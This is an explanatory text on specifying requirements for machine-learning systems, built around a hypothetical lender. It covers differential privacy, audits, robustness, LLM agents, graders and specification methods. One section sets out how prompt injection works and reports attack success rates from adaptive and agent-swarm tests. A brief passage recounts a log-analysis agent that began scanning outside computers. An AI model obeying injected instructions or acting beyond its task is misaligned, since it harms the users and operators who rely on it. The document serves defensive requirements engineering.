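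Near and Darais report a consensus that $\varepsilon \le 1$ gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations use values up to 20. Near and Darais regard the choice of $\varepsilon$ as an open research question.

### The budget and the unit

Privacy losses accumulate. If the lender runs ten analyses of the same data, each with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total loss is at most 1. If it retrains its model every month on the same borrowers with $\varepsilon = 1$, adding the losses gives a limit of 12 after a year, which is so weak that it rules out almost nothing. More careful accounting gives a smaller figure, but the requirement still has to limit the total loss over a stated period, not just the loss from each release.

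A privacy requirement also has to specify what counts as one person's data. Near and Darais consider this choice more important than $\varepsilon$ in many ways. In their example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. A guarantee that protects only single purchases would hide whether the total was 632 or 633, but not whether this customer bought hundreds. A lender that protected only single payments would have the same problem with a borrower who made 36 of them.

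VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain part of a document or several documents. The developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a document that appears in seven sequences, applying the definition seven times gives an $\varepsilon$ of 14 instead of 2.

A privacy requirement for the lender, with invented limits, could read:

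> The attacker may have a full copy of every model the lender releases, and may know every borrower's record except one. Training shall satisfy $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 10^{-8}$, for datasets that differ in all the records of one borrower. These limits cover all the models the lender trains on the data over five years. The engineers shall use a published, tested software library for the noise and the accounting. Before each release, an auditor shall attack a model trained by the same procedure with 1,000 invented borrowers added. If the attack shows with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2, the lender shall not release the model.

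The limits don't cover the error rates that the lender publishes for each group to meet its transparency requirement. These rates also come from borrowers' records, so the lender must either add noise to them or assess their privacy risk separately.

### Audits and proofs

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on leakage that covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. An audit gives a lower limit, because a successful attack shows that the system leaks at least as much information as the attack extracted.

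The auditor invents a set of records, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the training data. The auditor then runs an attack to tell the added canaries from the rest. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) scores each canary by how much training raised the probability the model assigns to it. The attack classifies a canary as added if its score is above a cut-off.

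Let TPR be the share of added canaries that the attack recognises, and FPR the share of the others that it wrongly picks. The definition of differential privacy requires $\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$, and therefore

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose the attack recognises 300 of 1,000 added canaries and wrongly picks 10 of 1,000 that were not added. With a negligible $\delta$, the formula gives $\ln 30$, or 3.4. Luck may have helped the attack, so the auditor should use a lower confidence limit for the TPR (27.2%) and an upper one for the FPR (1.8%), as *SnapAudit* (2025) does in a related calculation. If the canaries are independent, the auditor can then be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.7. If the supplier promised 2, there is either a mistake in the proof or a bug in the code.

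The number of canaries limits how large an $\varepsilon$ an audit can detect. Even if the attack identified all 2,000 canaries correctly, the confidence limits would show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 5.6, so the test could not refute a claim that $\varepsilon$ is at most 8.

A low audit result is weak evidence of privacy, because a better attack might find more leakage. Modi and colleagues report that under several threat models, the best audits of DP-SGD come within 30% of the proven limit. Other audits fall far below it. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of a language model trained with $\varepsilon = 5$ that estimated 0.086 in one setting.

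Modi and colleagues also built a filter that removes suspicious records during training. With the filter, a wide range of existing audits gave results close to zero, while the proven limit stayed the same. They say the filter may make training more private than anyone can yet prove, or the audits may be missing privacy leaks. In either case, the model would meet a requirement that limited only the audit result.

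The choice of canaries greatly affects how much leakage a test detects. Mitchell and colleagues trained a language model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries added. They generated the canaries using a language model with its randomness turned up, which produced unusual but mostly readable text. These canaries exposed more leakage than random strings or invented personal details. When the researchers trained with differential privacy, these canaries revealed leakage in some cases where every other kind revealed little.

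They also tested the common idea that it is safe to release artificial data in place of the model. They used their trained model to generate 100,000 artificial emails and trained a second model on them. By attacking the second model, they could still recognise many of the original canaries and complete some of them. The artificial data leaked less than the original model, but a lender that shares artificial loan records should still count them against its privacy budget. Mitchell and colleagues describe a good audit result as necessary but often insufficient, and recommend formal methods as well.

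### Robustness within a distance

Attackers can also make a model fail by changing its input. In the best-studied case, someone alters an image so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier gives a different answer. Hu and colleagues' image tests, which are based on human perception, apply randomly chosen changes such as frost and blur. An attacker searches for the worst change, so a model could pass those tests and still be vulnerable.

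Adversarial robustness is correct behaviour on inputs that an attacker has chosen within stated limits. The usual way to state the limits is a distance. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le r$$

Here $\|x'-x\|$ is the distance between two inputs, often the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers. A stable answer satisfies local robustness even if it is wrong, so engineers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test cases on which the answer is both correct and provably stable.

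Trying many attacks can't prove robustness, since the next one might succeed. Randomised smoothing can. It replaces $F$ with a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times, runs $F$ on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $F$ gives the most common answer with probability $p > 0.5$, then no change smaller than

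$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching value of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or 1.16.

The formula works because moving the input only shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and the old and new distributions overlap. In the worst case, a move of distance $r$ lowers the probability of the winning answer from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. If $r$ is below $R$, this probability stays above one half and the answer keeps its majority.

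Engineers must estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 1.37. With 10,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.72. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the slowness of this sampling, in both prediction and certification, as the method's main weakness. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$ but makes the images harder to classify. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

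### Why distance is a poor description of the threat

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against any change with a Euclidean distance of less than 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size would alter each colour value by a third of a step on the usual 255-step scale. An attacker with a sticker has no reason to stay within this limit. A white sticker on a black patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1% of the image but changes it by a distance of about 35.

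Distance fits the lender's threat even less well. If the form records income in thousands of euros and age in years, an extra €1,000 of income counts the same as an extra year of age. But a dishonest applicant can overstate an unverified income by any amount and can't change a date of birth that the lender checks against a passport. Stability may also be undesirable, because a genuine €5,000 difference in income should sometimes change the decision.

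The lender can describe the possible attack directly:

> No change to the fields that the lender does not verify shall turn a refusal into an approval.

Suppose the unverified fields are the loan's purpose (12 options), the number of dependants (0 to 10) and years at the current address (0 to 50). They have 6,732 possible combinations, so engineers can run the model on all of them for any application and get a definite answer without smoothing. Leaving those fields out of the model is an even simpler way to meet the requirement.

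### Prompt injection and attack success rates

Lenders could use a language model to read payslips and bank statements. The model receives both its instructions and the documents as text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, a third party exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will read, hoping that the model will follow them instead of doing the user's task.

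Testers measure danger by the attack success rate, the share of test scenarios in which the attacker achieves a stated goal. For a long time they mostly used fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used automated search and a competition with more than 500 people, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

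A fixed test can even rank products in the wrong order. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), researchers tested seven AI agents that browse the web, each on 1,024 tasks. They began with a fixed attack and then allowed up to 64 attempts, revising the attack according to how the agent responded. These are the results for four of the agents:

| Model behind the agent | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
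|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |

A buyer who looked only at the fixed attacks would have preferred GPT-5.5 to Sonnet 5, even though adapted attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5.

Part of the increase comes only from making more attempts, as with the fraudster's 1,000 forgeries, so a success rate means little unless the requirement states the number of attempts.

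A security requirement also has to specify how capable the attacker is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 cooperating AI agents searched for injections in 100 scenarios. The goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising something dangerous. With three weaker models as the attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in only 66% when the limit rose to 320 attempts. Three leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, resisted in 1% to 5% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

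An attack's success also depends on what the attacker can see. One of the weaker attackers had failed in every scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, but succeeded in 8% of them once it could read the model's reasoning. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's usual protections around its models, so these figures apply to the models alone and probably overstate the risk of the finished products.

A system that scored perfectly against last year's attacker can therefore still fail often against this year's. The lender's requirement could state that a test result expires after a short period and that the system must be retested whenever a substantially stronger attacking model appears.

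### Requirements on the model and on the system

The lender could demand that the model resist at least 95% of attacks, or it could restrict what the model can do when an attack succeeds. The evidence favours relying mainly on restrictions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences meant to keep secrets from leaking, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such filters work when a program can recognise what must not get out, like a password, but they would be less useful against a subtly false summary of an applicant's finances.

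Another approach limits the actions an agent may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, which enforces such limits outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a messaging application and 19% in a banking one. With it, the average success rate across three applications was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for adaptive attacks designed to get past Progent. The researchers call the contrast with defences inside the model only suggestive. They wrote their adaptive attack by hand from one template, which is a much weaker test than the searches by Nasr and colleagues.

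Limiting an agent's permissions protects against some attacks better than others. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 7.9% of tasks where the goal was to change something in an application, but in 40.57% where the goal was only to make the agent give a particular answer. An agent without permission to make payments can't make a fraudulent one, but it can still give a loan officer the wrong income figure.

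In Jackson's terms, a requirement on the model tries to make true the assumption that it ignores instructions in documents. A requirement on the system can remove the need for that assumption. The lender could combine the two:

> The component that reads documents shall have access only to the current application and shall not be able to approve a loan or send a message. It shall return an income, a date and an employer from the official company register, and the system shall reject any other output. If the income differs by more than 5% from the salary payments in the applicant's bank records, a loan officer shall decide. Before release and every six months, testers who know all the defences shall attack the component in 300 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each, using the most capable attacking model available to them. If they change the recorded income without triggering a review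 in more than 3% of scenarios, the lender shall not use the component.

Engineers can verify the restrictions on access and output as they would in conventional software, by assuming that the model returns whatever the attacker wants. Restricting the employer field to entries in a register also prevents an attacker from using it to pass instructions to another model. The comparison with bank records works only if the lender gets them directly from the bank, because an applicant who can forge a payslip can forge a matching bank statement.

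## How are requirements set for language models and agents whose output varies between runs?

The lender's credit model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns a prediction. Suppose the lender also wants an assistant that answers borrowers' messages, looks up their accounts and moves payment dates when the rules allow. Developers would probably build this as an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, called tools.

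Borrowers can write anything, so nobody can list the agent's inputs in advance. The same message can also produce different replies. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) points out that this can happen even at settings meant to remove randomness, because small numerical effects occur and the supplier's computers process requests in changing batches. The supplier may also update the model without telling its customers.

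Developers control the agent largely through a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each message. They implement a requirement such as "Never promise that a loan will be approved" by adding that same sentence to the prompt.

Researchers have studied how to test agents far more than how to set requirements for them. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* and found that the largest share of contributions concerned testing and the smallest concerned requirements.

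### How teams arrive at their requirements

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 people who help decide what agents should do. Most were software developers, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They recruited new people to fill gaps in the explanation, and stopped when the last 11 interviews had added nothing new.

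They call the result Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery, or BARD. It describes a loop with four phases:

1. **Scoping.** The client brings a vague need. The team decides which parts need an agent and which parts ordinary software can handle, and often builds a quick prototype instead of writing a specification.
2. **Building.** The team writes the prompt and chooses the model and tools. One interviewee said that prompting takes 80% of the work.
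3. **Evaluating.** The team runs the agent on test sets and unusual cases, often several times each, and the client decides whether the results are good enough.
4. **Discovering.** Failures reveal requirements that nobody had written down. In one project, an agent built to analyse log files took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers. An interviewee proposed rewriting its prompt.

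A conflict, which Cannavale and colleagues call a tension, drives each move to the next phase:

| Move | Tension | Usual resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping to building | Is the prompt a requirement or part of the implementation? | Treat it as a requirements decision made in a technical discussion |
| Building to evaluating | Tight control makes the agent predictable but less useful | Accept some variation and set limits according to the risk |
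| Evaluating to discovering | The people who build the agent are not the ones who accept it | The client has the last word |
| Discovering to scoping | A fixed specification cannot anticipate what failures reveal | Rewrite the requirements as evaluation criteria |

The main finding, in the last row, is that a requirement such as "the assistant shall handle changes to payment dates" becomes a set of test requests, a description of acceptable behaviour and a pass mark. One interviewee argued that defining requirements and defining evaluation criteria should be the same activity. This is close to Berry's proposal to specify a model through measures and their acceptable values, although these teams mostly came to this approach by watching their agents fail.

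One small project did not follow the loop. Its team wrote a simple specification at the start, and the interviewee called those first requirements "pretty spot on". A team can therefore sometimes settle its requirements early despite variable output, at least when the task is narrow and well understood.

Cannavale and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, referrals and a LinkedIn post. All 36 worked in Europe or North America, 26 of them in teams of eight or fewer. The researchers did not examine any prompts or test suites, so the theory relies on what people said they did. Six interviewees later confirmed it, which is weak support for a theory built from their own statements. The theory may also fit less well in heavily regulated fields such as lending, where rules require more specification in advance. Because the study did not compare outcomes, it can't show that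 discovering requirements this way produces better agents.

### What happens to requirements the prompt leaves out

Some of Cannavale and colleagues' interviewees said that the prompt often serves as the main requirements document. Experiments by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, suggest that relying on the prompt in this way is risky. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, and measured how often the output met every requirement, stated or not.

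In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement more than 98% of the time even though it was unstated. This share was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

These defaults were fragile. When the prompt did not ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. Across the model updates tested, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as for stated ones.

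Listing every requirement in the prompt did not ensure that models met them all. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. If the failures were independent, an 85% average would mean that at most 5% of answers met all 19 requirements. These models are old, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. The study covered only 60 requirements and used prompts written for the experiment.

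Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements and testing all of them whenever the model or prompt changes. The prompt then needs only the requirements the model would otherwise miss. An automatic search for the best selection of requirements to include improved performance by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%. But this works only if the list exists outside the prompt. Suppose the lender deletes "give dates in full" because its current model always does so. If the prompt is the only record, nobody will think to test the date format when the supplier changes the model.

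### Average, worst run or consistency

The requirement "The assistant shall succeed 95% of the time" can describe very different products. One agent might always succeed on 95 of every 100 requests and always fail on the other five. Another might have a 95% chance of success each time it tries any request. If every request is run eight times, the first agent succeeds on all eight runs for 95% of requests. The second does so for only about $0.95^8$, or 66%, of requests, assuming its runs are independent.

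| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 95% | 95% |
| Requests with at least one success in eight runs | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Requests with eight successes in eight runs | 95% | 66% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.81 |

Researchers call the second row pass@8 and the third pass^8. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats average success as a measure of capability and success on every run as a measure of reliability. The last row uses a formula equivalent to one from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*:

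$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\,(1-p_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so a consistency requirement needs a success requirement beside it. It must also fix the number of runs. An agent whose success on each task is a coin toss has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

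The choice between A and B depends on how the lender would use the agent. If staff can recognise the requests that A fails on, they can handle those themselves and rely on A for the rest. B is better if something can detect a failed attempt and start another.

Real agents differ in the same way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Software checked whether the agent had left the company's records in the right state and changed nothing else.

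| Model | Average success | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra is dependable on more than twice as many tasks. Its successes are concentrated on particular tasks, as agent A's are, so estimating its dependability by multiplying its average by itself would have been badly misleading. That calculation gives $0.583^{20}$, or about two in 100,000.

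This also affects the sample size. If all 10,140 runs were independent, the standard error of GPT-6 Astra's average would be about 0.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues calculated it across tasks and got 2.0 points. Estimating how the agent would do on other requests requires new tasks, because repeating a task only shows how much the agent varies on that task.

No amount of testing can guarantee that a severe failure will never happen, so requirements have to limit the probability of such failures or prevent them by design. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, then subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks and an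 agent that commits the mildest kind in 4% therefore both score 0.99. The lender should set a separate limit for each kind of severe failure.

A requirement for the assistant, with invented limits, could read:

> When a borrower asks to move a payment date, the assistant shall make the change the lender's rules require and no other. Testers shall draw 300 past requests at random and run each one eight times, starting each run from a fresh copy of the accounts. At least 279 requests shall succeed on all eight runs. No run shall change another borrower's account. Testers shall repeat the test on newly drawn requests whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change.

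If the assistant passes, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such requests would succeed in all eight runs. It can also conclude that fewer than 1% of requests would lead the assistant to change someone else's account in any of eight runs.

### When another model does the grading

Software can check whether a payment date moved but can't easily judge whether a reply was clear or polite. People can grade replies against written criteria, but this is slow, so teams often have another language model do it. That model's mistakes then affect the result.

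Suppose the lender allows at most 5% of replies to be faulty, and its grader flags 70% of faulty replies and 10% of good ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit $\alpha$ on faulty replies into a limit $\alpha'$ on flagged replies:

$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$$

TPR is the share of faulty replies that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of good replies that it flags. Here $\alpha'$ is 10% plus 60% of 5%, or 13%. If the lender allowed at most 5% of replies to be flagged, even a flawless assistant would fail, because the grader flags 10% of good replies. With a lenient grader, an assistant that should fail can pass. If the grader flags 50% of faulty replies and 1% of good ones, an assistant with 8% faulty replies has only 4.9% of its replies flagged and passes.

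Grading errors also distort comparisons. With the first grader, an improvement from 80% to 90% good replies raises the measured pass rate only from 78% to 84%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate $\theta$ from the measured pass rate $\hat p$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $q_1$ is the share of good replies that the grader passes (0.9 here) and $q_0$ is the share of faulty replies that it flags (0.7). A measured 84% gives $0.54/0.6$, or 90%.

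The team has to estimate the grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with people's, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 150 good and 50 faulty replies, and the grader then judges 10,000 new ones. To keep the risk of accepting a bad assistant at 5%, Feng and colleagues' method lowers the limit on flagged replies from 13% to about 9.1%. A flawless assistant would probably fail, because the grader flags 10% of good replies. If people instead graded 59 random replies and allowed no faults, a flawless assistant would certainly pass, and the risk of accepting a bad one would still be 5%. A model grader is useful for this purpose only if it is accurate enough and people have labelled enough examples.

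Correcting a grader's errors with a formula doesn't help if nobody uses its results. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the automatic check that decided whether the agent passed flagged none. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote 114 notes about faults in the order or its confirmation. It recorded 113 of them under brand voice because it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The automatic check did not use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke one of a few hard-coded rules. The team had never made "the order shall match what the customer confirmed" a criterion that could block a release.

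Adding graders helps less than it might seem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one grading model was confidently wrong. In 73 of those cases, the median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer.

### Checking the output before it takes effect

The lender can also let the model's work vary while controlling what that work can change. Mandl and colleagues call their version of this design a Deterministic Envelope. Before each run, the team records the starting state, the prompt and the model version, and fixes the conditions that the result must meet. The agent can then take any steps its permissions allow, but its result is only a proposal. The system adopts the result only if it passes an exit check against those conditions.

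The conditions cover only the properties that matter to later steps. If $\pi(y)$ is the list of those properties for a result $y$, two results count as equivalent when

$$\pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

For a change of payment date, the list might contain the account number, the old date, the new date and any other changed fields. Two runs are equivalent if they propose the same change, even if they look up the account in a different order. The exit check could confirm that the account belongs to the sender, that the new date is within 14 days of the old one, and that nothing else has changed. These conditions also limit what an attacker can achieve through prompt injection.

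The check must run before the agent does anything the lender can't undo. For example, it must run before the agent sends a payment, while the instruction can still be held back.

What a check covers matters as much as when it runs. Mandl and colleagues cite an experiment on regulated tasks in which validating the agent's output had mixed effects on whether repeated runs matched. Checking the agent's plan against a fixed format before it could use any tools removed the remaining variation in most configurations. But an agent can make the same mistake every time, and a check on format alone would accept a change that goes through but leaves the records in the wrong state, such as an update to the wrong record. An average of 10% of failures in Li and colleagues' tests involved such a change.

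An exit check also turns some errors into refusals. Suppose the assistant gets 950 of 1,000 requests right, and the check catches 45 of the 50 errors without rejecting any correct results. Only five wrong changes take effect, but 45 borrowers are still waiting. The requirement has to specify what happens to them. Running the agent again would help if it behaves like agent B, but if it behaves like agent A, it will keep failing and a member of staff should take over.

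### Discovery or drift?

If teams discover requirements by watching the system, they may end up requiring whatever it already does. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" after a study in which nine people graded a language model's outputs. When the model's task was to extract names from social media posts, two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most items. Participants also added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The study concludes that criteria may never fully settle, because they depend partly on the outputs people see.

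Adding a criterion and loosening one carry different risks. One of Cannavale and colleagues' interviewees described a team that noticed its agent was confident without good grounds. The team added a requirement against this, and the product manager delayed the release. The stricter standard reflected a real need that testing had revealed. Loosening a criterion because the system often misses it lowers the standard to fit the product, and passing is then weak evidence that the product meets the need. Sometimes the original criterion was too strict, but the reason for changing it should come from the people the system serves rather than from the system's failure rate.

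People can specify some requirements before they see any of a model's outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), dietitians, mathematics teachers and lay people wrote criteria for a model's answers, first from the prompt alone and then after seeing three outputs. The experts drew heavily on professional knowledge at the first stage. For example, dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein for breakfast advice.

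Many of the lender's requirements likewise come from law, contracts and its own policies. It knows without watching an agent that the agent must never change the wrong account, so it can set that requirement before the first run. But it may have to see some replies before it can describe a helpful tone.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin and reporting each measure separately. The lender could follow this within each round of testing and revise its criteria between rounds. Testers could add a criterion at any time, but someone outside the development team would have to approve loosening one and record the reason. The next round would then need new test cases.

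## Which methods take a team from a vague goal to a checkable requirement?

Researchers have worked on this question for less than a decade. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, Breda, Valle and colleagues searched five databases in December 2025 and found 23 relevant studies, the oldest from 2019. Nineteen proposed a method or adapted an older one, but only two of those came with a software tool. Only five of the 23 were collaborations between universities and companies.

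The main methods differ in what a team does and what it has at the end:

| Method | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Goal models | Breaks a broad goal into narrower ones and marks which help or hurt each other | A diagram of goals |
| PerSpecML | Works through a checklist of concerns | A completed specification template |
| MLTE | Negotiates what the model needs, then describes test scenarios | A negotiation card and testable scenarios |
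| ING's fairness framework | Responds to prompts about fairness, which depend on each person's role | Fairness goals and a list of trade-offs |
| Causal models | Draws what causes what where the system will work | Requirements on data and model inputs |
| DARS | Agrees how people should label the training data | A negotiation card and labelling rules |
| REAL | Looks for failures and decides what to change | Revised requirements, data, model or system |

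### Goal models

The NFR framework, which Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues developed in the 1990s, starts from soft goals, such as "treat applicants fairly". These have no clear-cut test, so a design can meet them only to an acceptable degree. The team breaks each soft goal into narrower goals until it reaches design choices, then draws arrows to show which choices help or hurt which goals. For the lender, deleting postcodes from the data might help fairness but hurt accuracy.

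Another notation, i* (pronounced "i-star"), also shows the people and organisations involved and what they need from each other. An applicant depends on the lender for a fair decision, and the lender depends on the applicant for true information. Breda and colleagues found that researchers had extended i* and related goal models more often than any other approach.

One extension, GR4ML, links three views of a project. In the business view, the lender's goal of reducing losses leads to a decision (whom to approve) and then to a question a model could answer (who will repay?). The analytics view compares algorithms using performance indicators and soft goals. The data view shows how to prepare the records. Its developers reported on its use in healthcare.

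Goal models show why a requirement exists and which other goals it might damage, but an arrow marked "hurts" does not show how many good borrowers the lender would lose by deleting postcodes. *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds that goal models do not make it obvious what data a team needs to train the behaviour it wants. GR4ML gets closer to a checkable requirement because it includes indicators, but someone still has to choose the threshold, the target population and the confidence level.

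### Checklists, cards and prompts

A checklist can reveal requirements that nobody has thought of. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) describes PerSpecML, which covers 59 concerns in five groups: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. One concern is "forcefulness", meaning how strongly the system pushes its user to follow the model. This would prompt the lender to decide whether a loan officer can overrule a refusal. Another concern is which measures the model must meet and what values are acceptable, such as "accuracy X%", but PerSpecML does not help the team choose X.

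Villamizar and colleagues started with 45 concerns and showed them to a group of eight practitioners. They then tried the method with students on a toy problem, with practitioners on specifications of existing systems, and on two new projects at a large Brazilian e-commerce company. Participants found it more useful and easier to use with each trial, and it revealed components that the teams would otherwise have missed. The company's data science team adopted it for some projects. These results are encouraging about the method's appeal, but they do not show that the finished systems worked better. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) lists 60 concerns and combines PerSpecML with a method that organises requirements documents.

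MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation) gets closer to a test. As Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, describe it, the team first fills in a negotiation card. The card records the system's needs, the available data, how people labelled those data and where the model will run. The team then turns each need into a scenario with six parts. One for the lender could be:

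| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | A completed loan application |
| Source | An applicant using the website |
| Environment | 500 people using the site at once |
| Artifact (the part under test) | The credit model |
| Response | The model returns a prediction |
| Response measure | 95% of predictions arrive within one second |

The last row is a fit criterion for speed. For fairness, the team would also have to define the groups and find out who would have repaid, and the six headings cover neither step.

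*Multi-Level Fairness Framework* (Sethia, 2021), a master's thesis at the Dutch bank ING, presents a method made specifically for fairness. Sethia conducted nine interviews about three models and identified three needs: getting people to consider fairness, helping them specify it, and explaining it in terms that colleagues with different backgrounds understand. Her digital prototype gives model owners, developers and domain experts their own routes through case studies, types of inequality, fairness definitions and metrics. It prompts them to consider whether their goals are feasible but does not calculate feasibility. Sethia evaluated the prototype in four interviews. Such interviews can reveal confusing screens and missing information, but they cannot show that the bank's decisions would become fairer.

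### From domain knowledge to data requirements

Experts often know things about the world that a model cannot learn reliably from its training data. Heyn and colleagues' method turns this knowledge into data requirements in four steps:

1. Experts list causes and effects. In one example about a self-driving car, rain increases sensor noise and also lengthens the braking distance.
2. They join these into a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.
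3. They look for paths that would create misleading correlations. Here, sensor noise and braking distance rise together because rain affects both. The training data must therefore record rain and cover different amounts of it.
4. They check that the system can measure everything it needs, or find a stand-in.

Rain is a confounder, a common cause of two other things. The third step also finds colliders, which are common effects. Selecting data by a collider can create a false pattern.

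Suppose half the lender's past applicants had a high income and half had a good reference from an employer, with no connection between the two. If loan officers approved anyone with at least one of the two, every low earner in the loan records has a good reference, but only half of the high earners do. A model trained without the references will underestimate the risk of lending to low earners. The diagram therefore leads to two data requirements. The records must include references, and the lender needs outcomes for some low earners without a good reference.

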